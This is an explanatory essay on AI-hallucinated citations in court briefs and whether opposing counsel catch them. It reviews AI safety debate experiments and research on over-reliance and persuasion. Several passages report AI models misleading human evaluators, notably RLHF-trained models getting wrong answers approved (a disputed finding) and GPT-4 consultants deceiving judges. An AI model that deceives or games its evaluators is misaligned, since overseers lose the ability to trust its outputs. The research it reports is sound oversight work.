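In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, decided by the Seventh Circuit in June 2026, a man challenged an order to remove him from the United States. About half of the cases in his lawyer's brief did not exist or were not the Seventh Circuit decisions they were presented as. The brief also misstated testimony and the immigration judge's findings, according to a law firm's summary, Ancel Glink's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026). The court fined the lawyer who signed it $5,000. According to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, the judges asked the government's lawyer at oral argument whether the government should have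 noticed the errors, and indicated that its brief would have been stronger if it had addressed them.

Errors can go unreported even when there are two opposing parties. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, a woman who had tripped on a loose brick sued both a landowner and the city. Her appeal brief cited at least three cases that appeared to be fictitious and misrepresented the law in ten others, and neither defendant told the court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* (2026) reproduces their lawyers' explanations. The landowner's lawyer hadn't noticed that a legal principle in the brief was wrong. The city's lawyer said she had read all the briefs but had concentrated on a different issue, the one that concerned the city.

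In *Dec v. Mullin*, another Seventh Circuit immigration case from 2026, the two invented cases were in the section on the standard of review, where a lawyer recites how closely the appeals court should examine the decision below. Opponents seldom contest that section.

In all four cases, the side that missed the errors won. One would expect this if lawyers check the citations that could make them lose and skim the rest. A California Supreme Court decision directly contradicted Noland's argument about repeated motions, so her opponents could defeat it without looking up *Schimmel*. Opponents may be more alert when a false citation could change the result, and judges most need them to catch errors in those cases.

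But the pattern could have another explanation. All four cases were appeals in which the judges looked up the authorities themselves. If a false citation fools both the opponent and the court, no opinion reports it, and the side that missed it may well have lost.

For the same reason, these cases can't show how often opponents catch errors. The court that reviewed IBSpot.com's motion found far more faulty citations than the other side had flagged, but that is only one brief.

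The rate matters because it determines how much a clerk can infer from silence. Suppose that a share b of citations is bad, and that the opponent objects to a bad citation with probability h and never objects to a good one. The chance that a citation is bad even though nobody objected is

P(bad | no objection) = b(1 − h) / (1 − bh)

If 5% of citations are bad and the opponent would object to nine in ten of the bad ones, silence reduces the chance that a citation is bad from 5% to about 0.5%. If the opponent would object to only one in ten, the chance falls to about 4.5%, and the clerk learns almost nothing from the silence. The opponent's chance of objecting to a bad citation probably varies within a brief, from high for the leading case under a contested heading to low for background law.

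### When both sides file invented cases

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, both sides used AI and neither checked the citations. Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, had sued the city for breach of contract over legal fees. The city's brief for summary judgment cited one case that did not exist, and Withers's opposition brief cited two. The city cited three more nonexistent cases in a separate argument about fees.

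The city's lead lawyer had used AI research software that her firm had recently acquired. She told the court that it was designed for the places where the firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi, and then contradicted herself when the judge expressed concern. Withers's lead lawyer had drafted his brief with a program called First Drafts. Each lead lawyer had a local co-counsel whose signature was on the filings, but neither local lawyer had checked the citations.

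Judge Sharion Aycock discovered the invented cases when the court couldn't locate them. All four lawyers first learned from her order of December 10, 2025 that their own filings contained invented cases, so neither side can have alerted the other. She could not decide the motion for summary judgment on those briefs, and she cancelled the trial set for March 2026. In June she fined all four lawyers, barred the two lead lawyers from appearing in new cases before the court for two years, and removed the local lawyers from the case. The parties had to find new lawyers, unless Withers chose to represent himself.

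Withers's side cited two invented cases in the summary judgment briefs and the city cited one, but those counts would not have helped the judge decide who was right about the contract.

The city's lead lawyer insisted that her statements of law were correct even though the cases cited for them were invented. Judge Aycock considered this irrelevant to the sanctions. But if the lawyer was right, that would help explain why nobody objected, since an opponent has little reason to look up the authority for a statement he already accepts.

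### The growing expectation that lawyers check each other's citations

Eugene Volokh, the law professor who wrote the June 2026 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, at first thought that lawyers didn't need to check every citation in an opponent's brief. They would read the cases critical to the opponent's argument, but many citations support uncontroversial side points. Even with software that checks citations in bulk, someone has to examine each reported error, rule out typing mistakes and write up the result, and the client pays for that time.

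He changed his mind because judges have begun to criticize lawyers who fail to warn them. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota case from November 2025, Judge Laurie Miller found invented cases only after she held a hearing on the motion. The opposing lawyer admitted he hadn't reviewed the cases cited against his client. Judge Miller did not sanction him, but wrote that responding to an argument includes "a basic cite-check of the cases cited by the other side". A federal judge in Texas had already asked lawyers to flag such errors. Judge Aycock did the same in another case on December 19, nine days after her order in *Withers*.

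Volokh doubts that courts will sanction lawyers merely for missing an opponent's invented cases, but he now advises those with Westlaw to run its document checker on the other side's filings as well as their own.

The expectation that lawyers will catch an opponent's errors is not yet a formal duty. In *Dec*, the Seventh Circuit wrote that the opposing lawyer's failure to catch the errors "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree". Hoffee and Berman (2026) point out in *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* that this remark may not be binding, because the court didn't need it to decide the case. They also think Rule 11 would not support sanctions against a lawyer who overlooked an opponent's invented case, unless the lawyer repeated it in a signed filing.

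A lawyer can still lose money or legal rights by not checking. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty* (2025) calls checking "a form of financial self-defense". The California Court of Appeal refused to make Noland's lawyer pay his opponents sanctions, partly because they hadn't alerted the court and partly because they hadn't documented their fees. By contrast, MacMull, who did report the invented cases in *Flycatcher*, won fees and costs. In a California dispute over a pet dog, a man lost the right to complain about two fake cases in a ruling because his own lawyer had copied them from the other side into the proposed order.

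In ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*, Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, calls it "somewhat of a slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own filings are accurate. His objection has force, because a careful lawyer's client pays to find the other side's mistakes. It is weaker against courts that only refuse to award fees, since a lawyer who seeks repayment for answering a worthless brief could have avoided some of that work by exposing its flaws early.

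For a clerk, a basic check by the other side is useful but limited. It should expose cases that don't exist, but the Fifth Circuit observed in 2026 that the problem is now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognize. The opponent has to read the decisions to catch those.

### Opponents who can't check, or can't respond

The check disappears when the opponent doesn't take part, as in the default judgments in Los Angeles. It is also weaker when the opponent has no lawyer. People representing themselves may have no access to Westlaw or Lexis, and therefore no citator. Williams found no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of AI-generated legal writing. Fivehouse exposed a government lawyer's false quotations without a lawyer, but that one success doesn't show that most people could do the same.

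Cost can prevent checking even when both sides have lawyers. Suppose the bakery's lawyer charges $300 an hour and needs ten minutes to read each of 60 cited authorities. The check takes ten hours and costs $3,000. The bakery might pay that to recover a large loss, but a tenant suing over a $2,000 deposit would not. AI has made it much cheaper to produce 60 citations, but reading the cited pages is still comparatively slow. A party with more money can therefore file more citations than the other side can afford to check, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

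A false citation that first appears in a reply brief may go unchallenged even by a diligent opponent. Coldline's lawyer files the reply last, and the bakery's lawyer usually needs the court's permission to answer it. Noland's reply brief contained many fabricated quotations in addition to the 21 in her opening brief. A clerk with time for only a few checks has good reason to include authorities that first appear in a reply.

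An opponent's objection also needs checking. The lawyer making it wants the other side to look dishonest, and may present a wrong page number as a made-up citation. He may also have used AI to find the errors. Verma found that such tools flag some valid citations too, so a lawyer who forwards the results unread could accuse his opponent of errors she didn't make. The clerk can usually settle the matter by opening the source, which is much faster than checking the whole brief.

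### When both briefs leave out the same thing

Adversarial checking assumes that each side will supply what the other leaves out. The service log is an exception that has nothing to do with AI. It could help or hurt either side, but since only one side can win the motion, it should on balance favor one of them, and the favored side's lawyer would cite it if they judged this correctly. Both lawyers may still omit it, either because they fear the harm more than they value the benefit or because neither read as far as page 1,870.

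Both sides can also share a false premise. Suppose Coldline and the bakery had signed an amendment extending the notice period from 30 days to 60, but both lawyers worked from the original contract. Even on Coldline's account, which counts from March 3, the bakery would have had until May 2, so its April 20 notice was on time and the date the parties were disputing made no difference. The 30-day period would still appear as "Admitted" in the list of numbered facts, and the judge would have little reason to question it.

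AI drafting may make shared omissions more common. If both lawyers use the same model or search the same database, a decision that ranks too low in the results for one may also rank too low for the other. This is a hypothesis. A simple calculation gives an idea of how much it could matter. Suppose each lawyer has a probability a of missing an important decision that either of them would have cited or disclosed. Let ρ be the correlation between the two misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the lawyers always miss the same decisions. Then

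P(both miss it) = a² + ρa(1 − a)

If each lawyer independently misses 20% of such decisions, both miss the same 4%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss the same 12%. If their misses are perfectly correlated, both miss the same 20%, and the second brief adds no protection against this kind of omission.

The two lawyers' opposing interests should keep the correlation below 1. Coldline's lawyer asks the model for cases that enforce notice deadlines, and the bakery's lawyer asks for cases that excuse late notice, so their searches should return different results. Both lawyers are more likely to miss a decision that neither request describes well, or one too recent for either tool to include. For example, the bakery's lawyer might rely on *Pell* without knowing that a later decision overruled it. If Coldline's lawyer uses a tool with the same gap, her reply won't mention the overruling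 either, although it would help her client.

The known cases provide only indirect evidence. The lawyers in *Withers* used different tools and invented different cases, so the two briefs did not share an error. Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* recounts that Noland's lawyer enhanced his brief with ChatGPT and then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok, but the 21 false quotations still reached the court. Different AI systems can evidently fail on the same brief, but those errors were false quotations rather than omissions, and the result may reflect how he used the systems more than what they could detect. One could test this directly by taking old cases in which the court relied on an authority that neither side had cited, having one model draft both briefs, and counting how often both drafts omit it. Repeating the test with a different model for each side would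 show how much of the overlap comes from sharing a model.

Software that looks for missing authorities could reduce the risk. Judge Miller noted in *Nuvola* that lawyers can upload their own brief or an opponent's to Westlaw's Quick Check. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, also markets Quick Check Judicial, a version for courts that compares the briefs in a case and suggests relevant authorities they omit. In the freezer dispute, a clerk could use such a tool to look for the decision that overruled *Pell*. The check would be more independent if neither lawyer had used the same search system as the clerk. The suggestions would not include the service log, because they come from published law rather than the parties' evidence.

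## Experiments in which people judge debates between AI systems

It is hard to measure how often an opponent's objections lead a judge to the right answer, because most legal disputes have no known correct answer to check against. AI safety researchers have studied a similar arrangement using questions with known answers. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person who knows less than they do decides between them. The researchers want a way to supervise AI systems on questions that people can't check themselves. Their experiments also give some idea of how often a reader who sees only two opposing arguments decides wrongly.

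### Settling a long argument at its last disputed step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having people judge debates between AI systems in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until a person decides which one wins and which loses. Each debater attacks a weak point in what the other has just said, so the debate follows a single line of argument until it reaches a statement the person can check. The person therefore doesn't need to hear every argument on the question.

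"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a traveler choosing a vacation. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The choice now depends on one fact about passports. Neither debater has mentioned beaches or temperatures, but if both are good at debating, the traveler can assume that a stronger objection would have come up.

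This saves the most work when a claim is the sum of many small parts. Suppose the bakery claims $61,440 for lost stock and submits 1,024 invoices. Its lawyer states a subtotal for each half of the invoices. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong, and Coldline's lawyer says which. The bakery's lawyer then splits that half the same way. After ten rounds a single invoice is left, and the judge reads it. A dispute over N items takes about log₂ N rounds, so doubling the number of invoices adds only one round. Irving and colleagues describe the same method for checking a count of prime numbers.

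The method fails if Coldline's lawyer can't tell which half is wrong. More generally, the proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater with a false answer has to defend it wherever the opponent attacks, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. Irving and colleagues say that whether the assumption holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment in which the judge was a computer program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. The program was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when two debaters arguing for different digits chose them. The debaters could pick misleading pixels but could not lie about what a pixel showed. The paper also says that people might be worse judges than a program, because they may cling to a false statement they already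 believe, or lose track of a long debate even if they can follow each step. Another risk it lists is that one debater may be strong enough to tell lies that the other can't refute.

### When neither side can find the flaw

An argument can be false without having a flaw that is easy to point to. Suppose the bakery also claims lost profits, and its expert calculates them with a financial model that makes 400 assumptions. Coldline's accountant is sure from experience that the result is far too high. But each assumption looks reasonable, and she can't tell which ones are wrong without rebuilding the model. If she attacks one at random, the expert will probably defend it successfully, and the judge will see a failed objection.

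AI safety researchers call this an obfuscated argument. In the worst case, the debater who made the argument can't find the flaw either, so questioning that debater doesn't help. The judge can't settle the debate by checking the last disputed step, because the honest debater doesn't know which step to dispute. The objection goes back at least to a December 2020 post on the AI Alignment Forum, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) cites.

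Refuting a lie can also take too many steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original proposal let the honest debater take exponentially many steps, which no real system could do for a large problem. They designed versions in which the honest side can always win with a number of steps that grows much more slowly as the problem gets larger, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

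In 2025, the same three researchers answered the obfuscation objection with a procedure called prover-estimator debate. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, and doesn't have to say which of them is false. The prover then disputes one estimate as too high or too low, and the two debate that smaller claim in the same way.

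Coldline's accountant could use this approach by giving each of the 400 assumptions a 99% chance of being right. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. This lets her express strong doubt about the total without naming a false assumption, and the expert can't refute her just by showing that one assumption is sound.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as a way to mitigate obfuscated arguments. Its guarantee applies only if small changes in the estimates would not change the conclusion, so an honest argument that depends on 400 steps all being right may also fail. The procedure would also fit poorly with summary judgment, where a party normally has to cite particular evidence to dispute a fact. None of the experiments with people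 described below tested the procedure.

### Judges who saw little or none of the source

In the first experiments, people both wrote and judged the arguments. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used texts of about 5,000 words, mostly science-fiction stories, and questions with one right and one wrong answer. Professional writers read the texts and wrote a short argument for each answer, supported by up to three excerpts. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds per question to choose an answer. They alternated between three versions of the task: the text alone, the text with both sides' excerpts, and the text with the excerpts and the arguments.

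The workers answered more accurately when they were given the passages, but adding the arguments didn't improve their accuracy further. On the roughly half of the questions whose wrong answers had tempted both hurried and careful readers, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and passages, and 71.7% with the story, passages and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

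One possible explanation was that the two arguments didn't respond to each other. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 judges, selected for accuracy, up to five minutes per decision. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and the passages, and 72.2% after also reading the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant. The arguments still had no effect when the researchers gave the judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure.

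Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judge altogether, which makes their experiment a closer match for a court judge who hasn't read the record. Nineteen people at New York University, most of them undergraduates on its debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters could read the whole story, and each defended an assigned answer out of two. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story.

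The software highlighted in yellow the words a debater had taken from the story, so the judge knew they were verbatim. It also listed both sides' quotations in the order in which they appeared in the story. A debater could still quote a sentence misleadingly, but the opponent could respond by quoting the next one. In the freezer dispute, Coldline's lawyer might similarly quote "something was off" from page 112, and the bakery's lawyer could answer with the technician's reassurance from page 114.

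After each round, the judge stated how likely each answer was and chose whether to continue. A judge who gave the right answer probability p after continuing t times scored

log₂ p − 0.05t

This scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A judge who stops immediately and gives the right answer a 50% chance scores −1, while one who gives it a 5% chance scores about −4.3. The small deduction for continuing represents the judge's limited time.

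The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. They saw an average of 3.5% of the story in debates and 5.8% in consultancies. The average score in debates was −0.89, only slightly better than a judge would get by answering 50% at the start and stopping. The average in consultancies was −1.24, which is worse than a judge would get by answering 50% without questioning the expert.

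The researchers examined the roughly two dozen debates in which the judge chose wrongly. In 46% of them, the debater with the right answer had failed to present important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from that debater. In a third, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing their mind, which left the debaters no chance to respond. Some debates involved more than one of these mistakes. In consultancies, the most common problem, in 52% of errors, was that the judge never got the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

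Debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy is uncertain. It was barely statistically significant, and the researchers didn't develop the consultancy condition until June 2023, four months after the debates began. The advantage also disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations, responded poorly to its opponent's arguments and was bad at defending wrong answers. Human consultants arguing for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Debate may therefore be most useful against a skilled deceiver.

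In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested AI debaters with human judges, who again could not see the source. Some judges questioned the debaters, while others only read a finished transcript, as a clerk reads briefs. According to Carro and colleagues, the human judges benefited substantially. Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. If people respond the same way, more persuasive AI drafting would help a court that reads both briefs and harm a court that reads only one.

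The results of Parrish and of Michael don't necessarily conflict, because the two teams made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared readers who saw arguments with readers who saw only the passages both sides had chosen. Michael and colleagues compared two debaters with one consultant who was wrong half the time, which is a much easier standard to beat. They didn't test judges who saw both sides' quotations without the arguments. A clerk might therefore gain most of the benefit of debate by opening the pages cited in both briefs. Legal arguments may add more than arguments about short stories, however, since a quotation from *Brandt* is of little use to a reader who doesn't know what issue it bears on.

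### Judges who began with an opinion

A judge may begin a case with views about sellers, contracts or the parties, whereas few people have opinions about an obscure science-fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a topic on which people already disagreed. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge 121 factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block particles less well than surgical ones. Participants answered true or false, went through three rounds in which they could question AI systems that cited sources, and answered again. GPT-4o served as both debater and consultant.

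Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, across 448 consultancies. The consultancy average combines very different results from sessions in which the consultant was right and sessions in which it was wrong. The percentages in this table combine the groups that Rahman and colleagues report.

| What the participant heard | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
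|---|---|---|---|
| A consultant arguing for the correct answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| A consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| A debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |

People who heard only a correct consultant did better than people who heard a debate, but debate protected people from a consultant who was wrong. A judge who reads only one brief doesn't know whether the advocate who wrote it is right. In the default judgments in Los Angeles, the court usually heard only from the debt buyer.

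The protection was clearest for people with mainstream views. Their accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate and fell from 63.4% to about 56% with consultancy. Skeptics became more accurate with both methods, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant for them.

People remained overconfident after both debates and consultancies. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual outcomes, where lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Participants scored 0.335 after consultancies and 0.231 after debates, so even after a debate their stated confidence was only slightly more informative than always saying 50%.

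Carro and colleagues ran a similar study with a newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar topics. Across five experiments, 507 people judged statements about scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft and mirror molecules. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded exploratory research and then lost interest. The debater defending the true statement argued that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976 and that the ban had deprived it of profitable routes. The debater defending the false statement replied that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and participants had to choose without looking anything up.

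The table shows the results for each of the five groups. In the two discussion groups, the "after" figures are for the answers participants gave on their own, after reading a debate but before any discussion.

| Group | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
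| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before discussion with two AI systems | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Carro and colleagues' main result is that the share of people answering correctly rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant increase. Of the 92 people, 19 changed from the wrong answer to the right one and four changed the other way. Another 35 were wrong both before and after, so 39 ended with the wrong answer. The debate clearly improved the group's answers, but their final accuracy was not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options, because with only 92 people the range consistent with 57.6% is roughly 47% to 67%.

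The 16-point gain is also probably larger than is typical, because this group started with unusually low accuracy. The two discussion groups had also read a debate and answered the same question again. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain is smaller but based on more people, and the final accuracy is above chance.

Participants became more confident whether or not they became more accurate. After consultancy, their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, although their accuracy didn't improve. After debate, it rose from 58% to 68%. High confidence was still somewhat informative. Among debate readers who were at least 85% confident, 75% were right.

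One likely reason for the high error rate is that participants couldn't check anything. Readers of the supersonic debate saw two contradictory accounts and no source, whereas a clerk could look up Concorde in a minute. Michael and colleagues' judges couldn't read the source either, but software verified the quotations they saw, and the judges reached 84% accuracy. The two experiments differed in many other ways, including the participants and the questions, so the gap can't be attributed to the quotations alone.

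### Panels of judges

Appeals in American courts usually go to a panel of three judges, and Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote might work better than one person's decision. If each judge is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the chance that a majority of three is right is

3p² − 2p³

The 324 debate readers were right 58.6% of the time overall. If three judges each had that accuracy and made their errors independently, their majority vote would be right 62.8% of the time. If each judge were right less than half the time, the majority vote would be less accurate than a single judge.

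Carro and colleagues simulated voting using answers that 216 people had already given. They sorted these people into 72 groups of three who had read debates on the same question, and calculated what each group would have decided. Majority voting was right for 62.5% of the groups, close to what the formula predicts. Weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence raised this to 65.3%, the highest accuracy in the study, but the difference is only two groups, which is too small to show that weighting helps.

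Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% among people who talked with other participants for three to ten minutes after the debate. It rose from 54.3% to 57.1% among those who exchanged messages with two AI systems, but that difference could easily be chance. These participants were strangers in a short online chat, while appellate judges may work together for years and have time to look things up between conversations.

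Voting helps less when the judges make the same mistakes. Three appellate judges read the same two briefs and may rely on the same bench memo, so a vote won't correct an omission that both briefs share. In the freezer dispute, a single trial judge decides the motion, so there is no vote.

### From the laboratory to a contested motion

None of these experiments had people judge a legal dispute, and the earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review don't appear to have done so either. Parrish and colleagues said in a footnote that they weren't suggesting their method be used in actual courtrooms. Several differences between the experiments and a contested motion affect how well the results apply.

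The participants who judged the debates were online workers, students and researchers. Sitting judges have legal training and long practice in comparing arguments, which could make them considerably more accurate. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the better half of the participants who acted as judges were right in at least 90% of the debates between people, and two of them made no mistakes in 36. But they learned the correct answer after every debate and could improve, whereas a trial judge may find out about a mistake years later through an appeal, or never. These experiments do not show whether legal training protects a reader from a persuasive false argument on an unfamiliar subject.

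Length is probably a larger obstacle. Carro and colleagues' debates had at most 600 words, and Michael and colleagues' sessions averaged about 1,000 words. The freezer briefs run to about 60 pages. Debate works best when the two sides narrow their disagreement to a point the judge can check. A reply brief may do this, but lawyers also have reasons to raise every argument that might succeed. In Michael and colleagues' debates, a third of the wrong decisions were ones where the judge had stopped too early. A busy court reader has much more text to get through and a stronger reason to stop.

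The debaters also knew their source much better than many lawyers know a record, because they could read the whole story in one sitting and search it for quotations. Even so, in almost half of the debates that ended in a wrong decision, the debater with the right answer had overlooked or failed to use important evidence. Both sides are likely to miss more when the record is 2,400 pages long and the AI systems drafting the briefs may have seen only part of it. The 84% accuracy was therefore measured under unusually good conditions for finding omissions.

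Each question in the experiments had a correct answer, so the results are most relevant to the parts of a motion that also have one, such as whether the technician visited on March 5 or whether *Brandt* requires that the delay cost the seller nothing. They are less informative about whether noticing that "something was off" amounts to discovering a defect. Carro and colleagues avoided subjective questions because an experiment can show that a debate changed people's minds about such questions, but not that it made their answers more accurate.

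A legal case can also succeed when one of its arguments fails. In the original proposal, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments. This rule keeps debates short, but it would give wrong results in court. The bakery's lawyer could lose the argument about when the manager discovered the defect and still win the motion because Coldline knew about the compressor, so the judge has to consider both arguments.

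The experiments resemble litigation more closely in how they assign sides. Irving and colleagues wanted each AI system to choose its own answer, so that both could argue for the same one if it was true. The experiments instead assigned one debater the right answer and the other the wrong one, much as clients determine which side a lawyer argues. But the debaters were usually similar in ability, and often two copies of the same model, whereas the two sides in court may be much less evenly matched.

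Assigning sides to debaters also affects what a judge can infer from a false statement. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges usually turned against a debater they caught in an obvious lie, which made sense because one of the two debaters had to defend a wrong answer. This inference sometimes misled them, because a debater with the right answer could misread the story or, in at least one case, lie on purpose. The inference is weaker still in litigation, because a party with a good case may have a careless lawyer, and both sides may cite invented cases, as they did in *Withers*.

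These experiments differ from court in how quotations are checked, and courts could reduce this difference more easily than the others. Irving and colleagues warned that debate works only if the parts of the source shown to the judge can't be false. Michael and colleagues' software guaranteed this for quotations, but a judge reading an ordinary brief has no such guarantee. When a party files a brief, matching software like that in the Default Assistant could check its quotations from the record and link each one to its page. This would expose invented testimony and altered wording, but the opposing lawyer would still have to point out missing context.

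Researchers could test much of this directly by giving law clerks opposing AI-drafted briefs on questions with known answers, such as whether a record contains evidence that a seller knew of a defect. Some clerks would read both briefs, some only one, and some only the passages both sides quoted. Comparing the clerks who read both briefs with those who read only the quoted passages would show whether the arguments help at all, which the experiments with short stories left unresolved. Running each version with and without verified quotations would show how much of the benefit depends on readers being able to trust the quotations.

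## Time pressure, persuasive writing and over-reliance

Most people who judged debates between AI systems had no sources to consult. The clerk in the freezer dispute has both briefs, the cited cases and all 2,400 pages of the record, but can still reach a wrong answer.

One reason is that readers tend to take polished writing as a sign of careful work, which was safer before AI drafting. Coldline's brief is clear and well organized, so a clerk with an hour left may never turn to page 114, assuming that the brief's author read page 112 in context.

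What a clerk reads first and already believes can also affect the check. A clerk who first reads that the bakery discovered the defect on March 3 may treat March 28 as an excuse instead of a rival account. Psychologists call this anchoring, the pull of the first figure or account a person sees. Confirmation bias is the related tendency to seek evidence that fits an existing belief and give it more weight. A clerk who thinks that buyers often complain late may stop reading once page 112 seems to confirm it.

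### Measuring over-reliance

A reader can err by accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong or by rejecting it when it is right. Researchers therefore measure both how often readers accept correct output and how often they catch wrong output. Suppose two clerks review an AI-written bench memo containing 80 correct statements and 20 wrong ones.

| Clerk | Correct statements accepted | Wrong statements caught | Right overall |
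|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% |
| Checks and sometimes rejects | 68 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 80% |

The two clerks have the same accuracy, but only one of them protects the judge from any errors. If a share r of the output is correct, and the reader accepts a share a of the correct output and catches a share c of the wrong output, then

accuracy = ra + (1 − r)c

When r is high, a reader can score well by agreeing with everything.

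Even the catch rate doesn't isolate over-reliance, because a clerk who misses a wrong statement might have made the same mistake unaided. If the second clerk in the table would have got five of the eight missed statements right without the memo, only those five are cases of over-reliance. To count such cases, researchers need to know how people answer without the AI system. They can record a first answer before showing the output, or compare readers with a group that never sees it, as the default judgment trial in Los Angeles did.

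### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people on questions they were unlikely to know the answers to. In the first experiment, 192 online participants each received four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI system, an older OpenAI model, was usually but not always right. Its own answer was correct on three of each person's four questions. Participants recorded a first guess, questioned the system for as long as they liked, and answered again.

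Participants' first guesses were right 55% of the time and their final answers 71%, so talking to the system helped. But they would have scored 75% by adopting its answers. The published figures imply that participants ended up right on about 82% of the questions the system had answered correctly, and on 72 of the 192 (37.5%) it had answered wrongly. Even 37.5% overstates how well they caught its errors, since in 20 of the 72 cases the system itself argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants drew contradictions out of it, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both.

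These participants could consult only the AI system. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 similar questions over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then had about 20 minutes to research each question online, which is much closer to a clerk's position. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. The same happened among participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

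Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of the system's claims, whether or not that support was relevant to the conclusion. A clerk checking Coldline's brief could easily grow surer of March 3 in the same way, with every citation that checks out, even though none of the citations establishes whether the manager had discovered a defect.

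Overall, GPT-4's answers made little difference to accuracy. Participants who saw them were right 73% to 74% of the time, compared with 73% for a separate group of ten who only searched the web. Those who saw GPT-4's answers had a single answer from a source they knew to be usually right, whereas a clerk working on a contested motion has two opposing briefs and can't defer to both. The results therefore apply better to a clerk who starts from an AI-written bench memo, or who reads one brief closely and skims the other.

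Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward answers that people rate highly, may make AI text harder to judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested this by giving evaluators three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. After the training, evaluators approved wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 on programming problems, though the models had not become better at the tasks. The finding is now disputed. A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong reported serious bugs in the training code and a failure to reproduce the effect in one corrected experiment.

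### The persuasive effect of many claims

There is stronger evidence that AI text can change people's minds, though it comes from politics and fundraising. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Some persuaders were AI systems, and others were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters had helped choose the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, but the AI systems still shifted opinions 4.6 points further than they did.

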